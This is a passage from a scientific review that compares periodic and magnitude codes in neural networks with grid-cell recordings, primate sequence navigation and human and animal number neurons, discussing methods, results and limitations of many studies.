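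Both groups tested their accounts against the networks' behaviour, yet they still disagree about the same task. Their disagreement shows how hard it is to establish that two networks use the same algorithm, even when the networks are tiny and researchers can list every possible input. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* supports the coset account and extends it to modular addition. Exact cosets are not available when the modulus is prime, so the networks in this paper use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that a neuron responds to similarly. The paper conjectures that networks trained on any group will do the same, but the evidence comes mainly from modular addition and from rearrangements, and the groups in between remain to be tested.

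*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) proposes that researchers can compute where a network will end up before they train it. If the method works, part of the variation between seeds that looks like chance would be predictable from the task. The paper again uses rearrangements of five objects, with 40% of the pairs for training, and adds three tasks built from the same operation, such as applying b between a and the reverse of a.

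## Recordings of grid cells and of periodic signals beyond physical space

Researchers can retrain a language model with one factor changed, but they mostly have to study brains through recordings. An electrode close to a neuron picks up a brief electrical pulse, or spike, each time the neuron fires. If a camera tracks the animal at the same time, researchers can mark where the animal was at each spike on a map of the floor. For a grid cell, the marks form a triangular lattice. The evidence for this is very strong in rats and mice, but the evidence for similar codes in people, and for quantities other than location, is much less direct.

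### The lattice

Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005) recorded 211 cells in 14 rats and reported the grid pattern in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*. Earlier experiments had used enclosures too small to show it. In a round enclosure two metres across, each of 45 cells from six rats fired at the points of a lattice that covered the whole floor.

To measure the lattices, Hafting and colleagues slid a copy of each cell's map over the original and calculated how well the two matched at every offset. A regular triangular lattice should match itself best at six offsets, all equally far from the starting point and 60 degrees apart. The average distance ranged from 39 to 73 cm across cells, but the six distances for a single cell had a standard deviation of only 3.2 cm. Cells recorded on the same electrode had nearly the same spacing and orientation. Their phases varied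 over the whole cycle, so even a small group of neighbouring cells covers the entire floor.

A grid cell fires more strongly at some points of its lattice than at others. When the rats came back after 15 minutes, the peak rates at these points were weakly correlated with the earlier ones (r = 0.35), so the differences between peaks could carry a little information about which cycle the animal is in.

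Landmarks determine where the lattice lies. When Hafting and colleagues moved a card on the wall of a round box by 90 degrees, the lattices of all 24 recorded cells turned with it. But the spacing does not seem to depend on landmarks. The lattices of 33 cells kept the same spacing during half an hour of total darkness, although most of them shifted or blurred slightly. In an unfamiliar room, the lattice was visible from the start.

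In mice, however, Chen, Manson and colleagues (2016), in *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing*, found that complete darkness significantly disrupted the lattices, even in familiar enclosures and even when the cells that signal head direction still worked well. A lattice that depends only on the animal's own movements should blur as errors build up, so both results fit path integration if the rats made smaller errors or had other cues to correct them.

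### Modules and their spacings

Hafting and colleagues found wider lattices deeper in the entorhinal cortex, but they could not tell whether the spacing grows smoothly or in steps. Stensola, Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, recorded 968 grid cells in 15 rats, with up to 186 in one animal, and found steps in every rat. In one of them, the spacings of 62 cells clustered around four values:

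| Spacing | Ratio to the previous spacing |
|---|---|
| 38.8 cm | – |
| 48.4 cm | 1.25 |
| 65.0 cm | 1.34 |
| 98.4 cm | 1.51 |

Cells with the same spacing also had similar orientations, which often differed from those of cells with other spacings. These groups of cells are called grid modules. Stensola and colleagues found at most four or five modules in any rat, but their electrodes covered at most half the region's length, and they estimated that the total was probably in the upper single digits.

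Across rats, the ratio between successive grid spacings averaged about 1.42 at every step. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* reports that, across several studies, ratios ranged from 1.2 to 2.0 for single pairs of modules and from 1.4 to 1.7 for averages. Individual rats can therefore be quite far from 1.42.

Grid spacings differ between rats, with no preferred values, much as the frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' networks differed between random seeds. Unlike the periods of 2, 5 and 10 in language models, a rat's smaller spacings usually do not divide its largest exactly, so the modules do not all return to the same phases after one cycle of the largest spacing.

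### A torus in the activity of one module

When a rat walks far enough along one axis of the lattice, the same cells of the module fire again. The same happens along a second axis, 60 degrees from the first. The module's activity should therefore lie on a torus, with the two directions around it corresponding to two directions on the floor. In one of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' networks for modular addition, activity also lies on a torus, but the two directions around it correspond to the two numbers being added.

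Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this shape in recordings of 7,671 neurons from three rats. They identified six modules with 66 to 189 grid cells each. At any moment, the firing rates of a module's cells define a point in a space with one dimension per cell. Gardner and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce this space to six dimensions, which captured an especially large share of the variation.

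We would expect six dimensions because adding three waves that cross the floor at 60 degrees to one another produces a triangular lattice, and each wave needs a cosine and a sine to represent its phase. The same kind of pairs form the circles of the number helix. Any two of the three phases determine the third, so the points lie on a torus with only two cycles.

To test the shape, the researchers placed a ball around each point and expanded the balls until they merged. Holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes belong to the shape, while short-lived ones usually come from noise. A torus has one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these four features, and each feature lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

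A torus is expected on an open floor, because any large group of cells with shifted copies of one lattice will trace one as the animal roams. The other conditions are more informative. On a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, the lattices lost their strict regularity, but the torus remained and the cells kept roughly the same positions on it. Their positions shifted by an average of 31.5 degrees, compared with 135.8 degrees when Gardner and colleagues matched cells at random. During sleep, when the rat has no changing position to track, the torus appeared in five of the six modules in rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The cycles therefore seem to come from the network's own connections rather than the surroundings.

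*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the same toroidal shape in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still. The network kept both cycles even though the mice could move in only one dimension.

*The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) combined real recordings with a simple model and found that rhythms in the brain's activity play a key part in whether the torus appears. Shifting spikes by about a tenth of a second had little effect on the torus or the lattice. Because the method may depend on these rhythms as well as the lattice, a missing torus, as in some of Gardner and colleagues' sleep recordings, is weak evidence that the cells' activity is no longer coordinated.

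### Disrupting grid cells

Recordings show that grid cells carry information about position, but showing that the animal uses this information takes an intervention, as it does with language models. Dorrell and Whittington review several kinds of intervention. Damage to the entorhinal cortex impairs path integration, but it also destroys many cells besides grid cells. The most precise experiment they review removed one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other cells that respond to location intact.

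*Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model* used mice with a genetic form of early Alzheimer's disease, whose grid cells fire less regularly. The mice left a refuge in complete darkness, found a food pellet and had to return. The table shows how often they first touched the wall at the refuge.

| Group | Number of mice | Reached the refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 10 | 58% |
| Adult, healthy | 8 | 57% |
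| Young, Alzheimer's model | 12 | 38% |
| Adult, Alzheimer's model | 9 | 29% |

The researchers ran this test on different mice from the ones whose grid cells they recorded, so they could not compare the two measures within an animal. The disease also affects more than grid cells. Even removing a single receptor could change how the surrounding circuit learns. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence "specific and strong", which seems fair for the claim that path integration needs a working grid system. None of these experiments sets a module to a chosen phase and checks whether the animal goes where that phase predicts, which would be the equivalent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's test of the helix.

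Clark and Nolan (2024), in *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*, recorded grid cells in mice that had to remember a location. In some periods the cells fired at fixed places in the task environment, and in others they fired according to the distance travelled, regardless of where the mouse was. The cells could switch between the two within a session. When the task required path integration, the mice succeeded more often while the cells fired at fixed places. This is a correlation, and a lapse of attention could cause both a switch to distance-based firing and a mistake.

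### Where the lattice bends or disappears

Grid-cell lattices are imperfect even in a plain box. Stensola and colleagues found that many were stretched in one direction. Cells in the same module shared the same distortion, but different modules in one rat could be stretched in directions almost at right angles. The square box probably caused the two directions of stretch, because lattices in a round box were still elongated but had only one.

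A narrow track covers only a slice of the lattice. Along one of the lattice's axes, the firing places are evenly spaced. Along most other lines, the track passes close to some firing places and misses others, so the firing can look irregular even if the lattice is perfect. Several studies found that firing on tracks does fit such a slice. *Path integration maintains spatial periodicity of grid cell firing* found that firing on a circular track did not. For most cells, the distances between firing places stayed constant from lap to lap, as if firing depended on distance run, while a smaller group kept to fixed places in the room. The researchers suspect that the results differ because ordinary tracks have corners and U-turns and theirs did not.

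The periodic code is best established for animals on flat surfaces, because grid cells' firing places do not form a global lattice in three dimensions. Ginosar and colleagues (2021) recorded flying bats and found that a cell's firing places tend to keep a typical distance from their neighbours without forming a repeating lattice. Grieves and colleagues (2021) found irregularly arranged firing places in rats climbing through a three-dimensional frame.

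The lattice can also disappear on a flat floor. In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, 17 mice left a home base, searched for a lever that often changed position, pressed it and returned home for food. The researchers recorded 931 grid cells, which had normal lattices while the mice foraged freely. Maps from two foraging sessions had a typical correlation of 0.81, but the correlation between foraging and homing maps was only about 0.02 in the light and 0.01 in the dark. The lattices remained when mice foraged with the lever on the floor, so the lever alone did not cause the change.

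Pairs of grid cells that tended to fire together during foraging still did so during the task in darkness (r = 0.89 across 1,863 pairs). The researchers therefore trained an artificial network to read a module's phase during foraging and applied it to the homing task. The network recovered the direction of the mouse's movement from the changes in phase, and did so better than chance in all 24 sessions tested. This test resembles Fu and colleagues' test of probes on held-out numbers.

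The lattice disappeared from the maps because it moved during each trial. As the mouse set out, the module's phase depended on the mouse's position in the room. Once the mouse reached the lever in darkness, the phase depended mainly on the mouse's position relative to the lever. This effect was significant in 23 of the 24 sessions. The lattice had shifted without rotating, and averaging many trials with the lever in different places blurred the map. The lattice's orientation also drifted during long searches, and the drift predicted the mouse's direction home.

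The cells thus form a regular lattice on the floor only if they share a cycle and that cycle keeps a fixed relation to the room. The homing task changed this relation but left the cycle largely intact. It is less clear whether all modules shift together, because most of the mice in the decoding analysis contributed only one module. If the modules shifted by different amounts, their combination of phases would no longer identify the same location.

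### A sixfold signal in brain scans

Researchers can rarely place electrodes in people's brains, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in neural activity. It takes these measurements in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a huge number of neurons. If a voxel contains grid cells of every phase, their total activity is about the same wherever the person is.

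The grid cells in a module do share an orientation, however, so researchers test whether activity depends on the direction of movement. A triangular lattice looks the same after a 60-degree turn, so the signal should rise and fall six times as the direction turns through a full circle.

In the usual analysis, the researchers note the direction θ of each movement and fit the activity in half of the data with

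β₁ · cos 6θ + β₂ · sin 6θ.

The two coefficients give the presumed orientation of the grid, φ, which is one sixth of the angle of the vector (β₁, β₂). In the other half of the data, the researchers test whether activity follows cos(6(θ − φ)). If φ is 10 degrees, activity should be highest for movements at 10, 70 and 130 degrees, lowest at 40, 100 and 160, and so on around the circle. They use separate halves because some sixfold pattern will fit any noisy data if φ is chosen freely. They also repeat the test with other symmetries, such as fourfold and fivefold, which a grid should not produce.

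In *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 33 people who lengthened or shortened two parts of an artificial figure until it matched a target. Each change was a movement in a two-dimensional space with one axis for each part, though the participants did not know this. The table shows the effects in the right entorhinal cortex as Cohen's d, the average effect divided by its standard deviation across people.

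| Peaks per full circle | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.16 |

Only the sixfold effect was significant. Its size, 0.62, is medium by common convention but probably an overestimate, because Zhang and colleagues measured it in voxels they had selected for showing a sixfold pattern. This selection also biases the comparison against the other symmetries.

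Other results from the same study show how uncertain the link to grid cells is. Zhang and colleagues found a threefold pattern in the hippocampus (d = 1.06 at its peak in one analysis), which no one had reported for navigation in earlier recordings or scans. They attribute it to input from grid cells. The sixfold pattern also appeared outside the entorhinal cortex, in the anterior cingulate and insular cortex.

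Theory also gives a reason to treat a sixfold signal as a proxy for grid cells rather than a recording of them. In an ideal module with evenly spread phases, the total activity is the same at every position, and so for every direction of movement. A sixfold signal requires some further property; for example, the phases might cluster together, or some cells might respond to both location and direction and prefer the grid's axes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a path along an axis activates the same group of cells at a constant strength, while other paths give a more distorted pattern, but this does not by itself explain why the total over all the cells should change.

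### Concept spaces and value spaces

Constantinescu and colleagues (2016) first made this method prominent outside ordinary navigation. They used drawings of birds that varied in neck and leg length, so each bird was a point in a two-dimensional space. A bird whose neck and legs grow at the same rate moves through this space at 45 degrees to the axes, and one whose neck alone grows moves parallel to an axis.

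The participants had learned to connect certain birds with icons. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *How the Brain Makes Sense with Mental Maps* (2016), in the scanner they watched a bird change shape and then imagined which icon would appear if it kept changing in the same proportions. The signal varied with direction in a sixfold pattern in several regions, including the entorhinal cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Because the participants did not move through physical space, the result suggests that a grid-like code may also organise concepts.

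Nitsch, Garvert and colleagues extended the approach to changing values in *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* (2024). 46 people watched the values of two options change over three to five steps, then chose the one they expected to be worth more at the next step. Each sequence is a path through a two-dimensional space with one option's value on each axis. The participants chose correctly 87.7% of the time. Their entorhinal cortex had a grid-like signal whose orientation lined up with the axis that was most informative for the choice.

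The alignment could mean that the task anchors the grid, as the card on the wall did for Hafting and colleagues' rats. It also makes other explanations harder to exclude. Paths in some directions change which option is better, and these may require more attention. A signal related to difficulty would then also depend on direction, although it would need sixfold symmetry to pass the usual controls.

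The behavioural evidence for a two-dimensional map is weaker than the high accuracy suggests. Nitsch and colleagues found that people did better the further a choice lay from the diagonal where the two values are equal. But this distance is proportional to the difference between the values, so someone who tracked only that difference would show the same pattern. How fast people updated the values correlated moderately with their self-rated sense of direction (r = 0.34), but their overall accuracy did not (r = 0.11).

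A sixfold test in an abstract space assumes that the brain scales the two axes as the experimenters do. On a floor, a metre north is as long as a metre east, but there is no natural way to equate a centimetre of neck with a centimetre of leg. Stretching one axis changes the angles between directions, so if the brain scales the axes differently, the test could miss a real grid.

### Monkeys moving through a remembered sequence

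Direct recordings can avoid many of these problems. In *Mental navigation in the primate entorhinal cortex*, Neupane, Fiete and Jazayeri (2024) taught two monkeys a fixed row of six pictures. At first, the monkeys could see the row and used a joystick to slide it left or right at a constant speed until the target picture reached the centre of the screen. The row took 0.65 seconds to move from one picture to the next.

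In the main task, the monkeys saw only the starting picture and the target. The row of pictures moved invisibly while they held the joystick. To go from a picture of a banana to a picture of a monkey three places to the right, they had to hold the joystick to the right for 3 × 0.65 = 1.95 seconds. Neupane and colleagues trained the monkeys on 15 of the 30 possible pairs, and the monkeys did well on the other 15 from the first session, so they could not have simply memorised each answer.

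Many neurons in the entorhinal cortex fired in bursts while the screen was blank. To look for a period, the researchers compared each neuron's activity with time-shifted copies of itself and measured the height of the first peak in similarity. They counted a neuron as periodic if this peak was more than two standard deviations above the average for artificial data with no built-in rhythm. By this criterion, 231 of 614 neurons in one monkey (37%) and 311 of 864 in the other (36%) were periodic. Their period was at or near 0.65 seconds, the time between pictures.

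Several results connect this rhythm to the task:

- The monkeys' eye and hand movements had no such period.
- The rhythm was weaker between trials and on trials where the monkey made a mistake.
- The last burst before the monkey released the joystick came about 0.65 seconds earlier, and the ones before it fell near multiples of 0.65 seconds.
- When the monkey overshot the target, the period was slightly longer.

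These are correlations, since Neupane and colleagues did not disrupt the neurons, but together they make an accidental rhythm unlikely.

The activity of other neurons ramped up or down during the movement, and some neurons combined a ramp with bursts. Just before the monkey released the joystick, firing rates across the population depended linearly on the distance travelled. Distance explained much more of the variation in firing rates than the identity of the starting or target picture did. In ordinary timing tasks, ramps usually rise at different speeds to the same final level, but here they stopped at different levels and so provided a magnitude code for distance.

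It is still unclear whether the periodic neurons are grid cells. Pairs of these neurons kept nearly the same relative timing during the task and between trials (r = 0.84 and 0.86 in the two monkeys), as grid cells do. But their phases were more tightly clustered than those of rodents' grid cells, which cover the whole cycle evenly. Neupane and colleagues consider the comparison inconclusive and suggest that the neurons may belong to a separate network that stores landmarks.

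They also propose that the rhythm helps limit timing errors. When an animal times an interval without landmarks, the spread of its errors usually grows in proportion to the interval, much as Weber's law predicts for judgements of size. In a simulated network, each remembered landmark briefly slowed the activity and corrected part of the accumulated error, so the spread grew more slowly than the interval. A model with such resets fitted the monkeys' behaviour better than one without. In the recordings, the variability of neural activity also rose and fell every 0.65 seconds in 55% of one monkey's neurons and 43% of the other's.

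### How closely the monkeys' code resembles a helix

For the monkeys, the entries of a helix with one circle at time t would be

t, cos(2πt/0.65) and sin(2πt/0.65).

The ramping neurons could supply the first entry and the periodic neurons the other two. But a full circle needs periodic neurons with different phases. If they all fired at the same point in the cycle, they would supply only one wave, and the population's activity would trace a wavy line instead of a helix. The clustered phases suggest something between a wavy line and a helix. Neupane and colleagues did not fit a helix, so the resemblance is limited to the ramping and periodic components.

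The monkeys' cycle also has a different function from the period-10 circle of a language model, which helps to distinguish neighbouring numbers. The cycle returns to the same point at every picture, so it can signal that a picture has arrived but not which one. Distinguishing the second picture from the fourth requires the ramp or some other code. Because the cycle has a single period, there are also no residues to combine.

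The period of 0.65 seconds came from the spacing of the pictures and the speed of the joystick. In Neupane and colleagues' simulation, the network starts with modules of several periods, and learning strengthens the connections from the module whose period matches the landmarks. The monkeys worked with only one interval, so the experiment does not show how quickly the period would change with a new spacing or speed. Still, because its period comes from the task, this code is more like the decimal period of 10 in language models than like the spacing of grid cells, which persists in new rooms and in the dark. Neupane and colleagues suggest that silent counting may work similarly, with each count acting as a landmark that resets a timer, but they did not test this.

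## Recordings of number in the brain

The rhythm that Neupane and colleagues found in monkeys keeps time between remembered pictures and does not represent number. Studies of number have mostly found magnitude codes, both in behaviour and in the brain. But most of these experiments used only numbers below 10, and most of the analyses looked for cells with one preferred number or a response that changes steadily with number, so they do not show whether brains also represent numbers by their position in a cycle.

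### The mental number line

In a classic experiment, Moyer and Landauer showed adults two digits between 1 and 9 and asked them to pick the larger or the smaller one. Libertus, Woldorff and Brannon (2007), in *Electrophysiological evidence for notation independence in numerical processing*, report that people were faster and more accurate when the digits were further apart (the distance effect). At equal distances, people were slower and less accurate with larger digits (the size effect), so 8 and 9 were harder to compare than 2 and 3. Together, the two effects make performance depend on the ratio between the numbers, as Weber's law predicts.

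The standard explanation is a mental number line. On this view, the brain represents each number as a noisy position on a scale that is compressed at the upper end, and people confuse numbers whose positions overlap. People in Western cultures also tend to associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right, which is known as the SNARC effect. *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain* (Valério, Debray and colleagues, 2026) cites this effect as further support for the number line. The SNARC effect is weaker evidence than the other two effects because it shows that people order numbers but not how they space them.

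Animals show the same patterns when they compare numbers of dots. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) compared 20 people with two macaques and two carrion crows. Each subject saw a number of dots, remembered it briefly, and judged whether a second display had the same number. The table shows their Weber fractions, where a smaller value means greater precision.

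| Dots to remember | Humans | Macaques | Crows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5, shown together | not compared | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 4–30, shown together | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| 1–4, one after another | not compared | 0.31 | 0.59 |

With a Weber fraction of 0.55, a person or a monkey notices the difference from a target of 10 dots only half the time when the number of dots is 15.5 (10 × 1.55) or about 6.5 (10 ÷ 1.55). The people saw the dots too briefly to count them. The crows' score of 1.42 may make them seem less precise than they are, because the wrong answers in that test were so far from the right one that the birds had no need to be exact.

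### Associations between symbols

Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, proposed instead that written numbers are nodes in a network of associations, much like words, and that the two effects have separate causes. In their account, the size effect occurs because people see small numbers more often and so process them faster. The distance effect occurs because large numbers have stronger links with the idea of "large" and small numbers with "small". The link between small numbers and the left could be another association of this kind.

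In *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect* (2026), Krajcsi and Kojouharova write the two models as formulas. Without their adjustable constants, these are

Number line: difficulty = log(larger number / distance)

Associations: ease = 0.4 × distance + 1/x₁ + 1/x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers and 0.4 is a weight chosen for illustration. The fractions 1/x₁ and 1/x₂ stand for how common each number is.

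| Pair | Difficulty on the number line | Ease from associations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 9 | 0.25 | 3.41 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 8 and 9 | 2.20 | 0.64 |

Both models predict that 2 and 9 are the easiest pair to compare and 8 and 9 the hardest, so ordinary comparison times barely distinguish the models. Researchers have to change the frequencies or the associations. When Krajcsi and colleagues taught people new symbols for numbers and varied how often each one appeared, the size effect depended mainly on the frequencies.

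Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, tested the other half of the account. Their later work describes the method as leaving some numbers out of a session. If people compare only 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, for example, then 2 is the larger number in one of its five possible pairs, 3 in two and 7 in three. By this measure, 3 is as close to 7 as it is to 2. The distance effect followed how often each number was the larger one, not the numbers' values.

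If the distance and size effects both come from the ratio of the numbers, people with a strong distance effect should also have a strong size effect. Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026), in *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*, found this relationship for dots but not for two-digit numbers or decimals. But it appeared for symbols among participants who showed both effects clearly, so some people may use a number line for numerals too.

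In the first experiment, 33 people compared numbers from 11 to 99 with 55. With dots, they were slower above 55 than below it, as Weber's law predicts, because 55 and 65 are closer in ratio than 45 and 55. With numerals, they were slightly faster above 55 (556 milliseconds compared with 568), contrary to this prediction. But each step away from 55 sped up their responses less above it than below it, which fits a compressed scale.

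Brain activity gives some support to a common system for digits and dots. In experiments by Libertus and colleagues, people compared digits with 5, and an electrical response about 230 milliseconds after a digit appeared was stronger for digits close to 5. Sets of 8 to 30 dots produced the same pattern, but small sets produced the reverse. Libertus and colleagues attribute the reversal to the visual differences between very small and larger sets. However, *A comes before B, like 1 comes before 2* cites two studies that found no significant association between people's performance with symbols and their performance with dots.

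The association account is compatible with a periodic code. Garsmeur and colleagues mention parity (whether a number is even or odd) as one relation that a network of number symbols could contain, and parity repeats every two numbers.

### Neurons with a preferred number

Neurosurgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy, which lets researchers record single neurons while they do simple tasks. *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018) and *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero* (Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues, 2024) report such recordings from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex. Both studies found number-tuned neurons, each of which responded most strongly to a particular number.

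| | 2018 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9 | 17 |
| Neurons | 585 | 801 |
| Numbers shown | 1–5 | 0–9 |
| Task | add or subtract | even or odd |
| Tuned to dots | 92 (16%) | 121 (15%) |
| Tuned to numerals | 16 (3%) | 15 (2%) |

The evidence for neurons tuned to the number of dots is strong, including in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found. In the 2024 study, 41 of the 262 entorhinal neurons were tuned this way. The evidence for neurons tuned to numerals is much weaker. About 1% of neurons would pass the statistical test by chance, or roughly 6 neurons in the first study and 8 in the second, so a large share of the numeral neurons could be false positives.

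Dots and numerals also produced different kinds of tuning. In the 2018 study, a classifier identified the number of dots from the tuned neurons' activity 65.6% of the time and the numeral 38.8% of the time (guessing would give 20%). It mostly confused neighbouring numbers when they were shown as dots, but its errors with numerals hardly depended on how far apart the numbers were, as if each symbol had its own label. Six neurons responded selectively to both formats, and four of these preferred the same number in both, which is too few to show that dots and numerals share a code.

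Zero seems to belong on the same scale as other numbers. In the 2024 study, 25 neurons responded most to a display with no dots, and they fired more for one dot than for two, which neurons that only signalled an empty display would not do. The whole population's activity still clearly separated the empty display from displays of 1 to 4 dots. An earlier analysis of the same recordings had found a similar gap between 1 to 4 dots and 5 to 9 dots.

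Epilepsy may have changed these patients' brains, but healthy animals have similar cells. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* reports recordings of 376 neurons in two crows, including neurons that preferred one, two, three or four items. The neurons were in a part of the bird brain that researchers compare with the mammalian prefrontal cortex. In monkeys, Nieder and others have found number-tuned neurons in the frontal and parietal cortex.

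Monkeys can also learn to treat a shape as a sign for a number. *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex* describes 692 neurons recorded from monkeys that had learned this. One neuron responded most to two dots and to the sign for two. A similar link between dots and numerals is rare in the human recordings, although those came from another part of the brain.

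### Rates that rise or fall with number

Other neurons have no preferred number within the tested range. In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* (2026), Wu, Peng and colleagues recorded 467 neurons in the entopallium of two pigeons that matched displays of one to five dots. The entopallium is a visual area that sends input to the region where crows have number-tuned cells. Of the 191 neurons that responded selectively to number, 155 fired more as the number rose and 36 fired less.

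The rising neurons began to distinguish the numbers after 193 milliseconds on average, and the falling ones after 391. For both groups, a logarithmic scale fitted the firing rates slightly better than a linear one. Among the rising neurons, the logarithmic scale explained 88% of the variation, compared with 84% for the linear scale. In the individual birds, the logarithmic scale did not consistently fit better than other compressed scales, so the data show that the scale is compressed but not its exact form.

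With only five numbers, a neuron whose response rises with number is hard to distinguish from one that prefers 5 or a larger number, because both fire more and more from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to the different timing of the two groups and to cells that responded in steps, such as one level for 1 and 2 and another for 3 to 5. The rising neurons that Roitman and colleagues found in monkeys are more convincing because the displays went up to 32 dots. These neurons' activity began to depend on number within 100 milliseconds. In both species, such signals may be an early stage that later areas use to build cells with preferred numbers.

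### Maps of number on the cortex

If neurons with similar preferences lie close together, fMRI can find them even though each voxel contains many neurons. For *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers* (2023), Cai, Hofstetter and Dumoulin scanned seven people at 7 tesla, which allows unusually fine detail. They showed the participants one to seven dots and fitted each voxel's response with a single bell-shaped curve, whose peak gives the preferred number. In each half of the brain, they outlined six maps in which the preferred number changed gradually across the surface.

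The researchers then showed people the numerals 1 to 7 and asked them to press a button whenever the number went up by one. Of the six maps, only the one where the temporal and occipital lobes meet responded to numerals, and it was tuned to them only in the left half of the brain. An earlier study by the group had found no response to numerals in a parietal map, but its participants had only judged colours and may have ignored what the symbols meant.

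Electrodes test these maps more directly. *Intracranial recordings show evidence of numerosity tuning in human parietal cortex* (van Dijk, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) reports sites tuned to the number of dots in two of three patients. One patient's site responded most to seven dots and the other's to one, and neither responded to faces, houses or letters. The third patient had no electrodes over that part of the cortex. According to a news report by Hellmich of the Technical University of Munich, Simon Jacob and colleagues recorded from patients during awake brain surgery and found parietal neurons tuned to the number of dots and to numerals.

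### Fractions and whole numbers on one scale

Valério and colleagues tested whether a single scale could cover numbers that look very different. They scanned 20 adults at 7 tesla while showing them six whole numbers (0 to 5) and six fractions (1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/2 and 5/2). Participants judged whether each number was larger or smaller than the one before. In each of two runs, every number followed every other number exactly once, so the order did not give any number an easier set of comparisons.

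People took 808 milliseconds on average to compare two whole numbers and 1,192 to compare two fractions. The distance effect appeared in both cases and when people compared a fraction with a whole number. The logarithm of the distance explained performance better than the distance itself.

The researchers then applied principal component analysis to the brain activity for the 12 numbers. The first component separated fractions from whole numbers. The second put all 12 in almost perfect order of size, whatever their format. Together, the two explained 36% of the variation in the group's average activity. In individual analyses, the researchers found the first component in 14 of the 20 people and the second in 13.

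The activity pattern for 1/4 was more similar to the pattern for 0 than to the one for 4, although 1/4 and 4 share a digit, which helps to rule out a visual explanation. Several regions involved in mathematics showed this effect of size across the two formats, as did the hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex.

Valério and colleagues looked for a map by fitting a bell-shaped curve to each voxel's responses, once for whole numbers and once for fractions. The table shows how well the preferred values agreed between runs and between the two formats, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

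| Region | Whole numbers, both runs | Fractions, both runs | Whole numbers and fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior parietal cortex | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Whole intraparietal sulcus | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Middle frontal gyrus | 0.53 | 0.49 | −0.26 |
| Posterior inferior temporal gyrus | 0.31 | 0.58 | −0.11 |

All these regions had fairly repeatable preferences, but the shared map was mainly in the anterior parietal cortex on both sides of the brain. Voxels that preferred small numbers lay towards the front, and those that preferred larger ones lay further back and higher up. Very few voxels preferred 4 or 5, so the map is best established for 0 to 3. Individual maps varied considerably, but 14 people had the general pattern for whole numbers and 15 had it for fractions.

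The task may have helped create this common scale. People had to compare fractions with whole numbers, which is hard to do without converting both to a size. DeWolf and colleagues had earlier presented fractions and whole numbers in separate runs and concluded that the brain encodes them differently. Valério and colleagues think that the scale probably exists before the task and that the comparison strengthens it, but they accept that the brain may create it only when a task requires it.

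In some analyses, the 12 numbers followed a curve instead of a straight line. Valério and colleagues suggest that the bend could reflect number-tuned neurons, or that it could arise because numbers near the ends of the range are easier to judge. It could also be an artefact of the method they used to plot the numbers in two dimensions. The curve does not return to its start, so it is not evidence of a cycle.

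### Why these studies could have missed a periodic code

None of the studies above reports a periodic code for number, but they were not designed to find one, so their results are not evidence against it.

The most common obstacle to detecting a periodic code is the narrow range of numbers tested. Between 0 and 9, each last digit occurs only once, so a neuron that responds only to 7 would give the same results as one that responds to 7, 17, 27 and so on. Shorter periods could show up in this range. With a period of 5, for instance, a neuron that responds to 2 would also respond to 7. The statistical test that Kutter and colleagues used in 2024 could have selected such a neuron, but they would then have assigned it a single preferred number. Their average tuning curves fall with distance from the preferred number, which suggests that such neurons are not common, but averaging can hide a few.

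Detecting a period of 2 takes only a handful of numbers. In their 2024 study, Kutter and colleagues tested whether each neuron distinguished even numbers from odd ones. They excluded those that did because the patients were deciding between even and odd, and a neuron that reflected this decision would look the same as one that represented parity. But this also removed the cells that could have been part of a period-2 code.

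The whole numbers in Valério and colleagues' study alternate between even and odd, but their analysis of the activity patterns did not include parity as a factor. A period of 5 would be harder to detect in their data. It would make the patterns for 0 and 5 similar, but they could also be similar because these numbers are the extremes of the range and people found both easy to judge.

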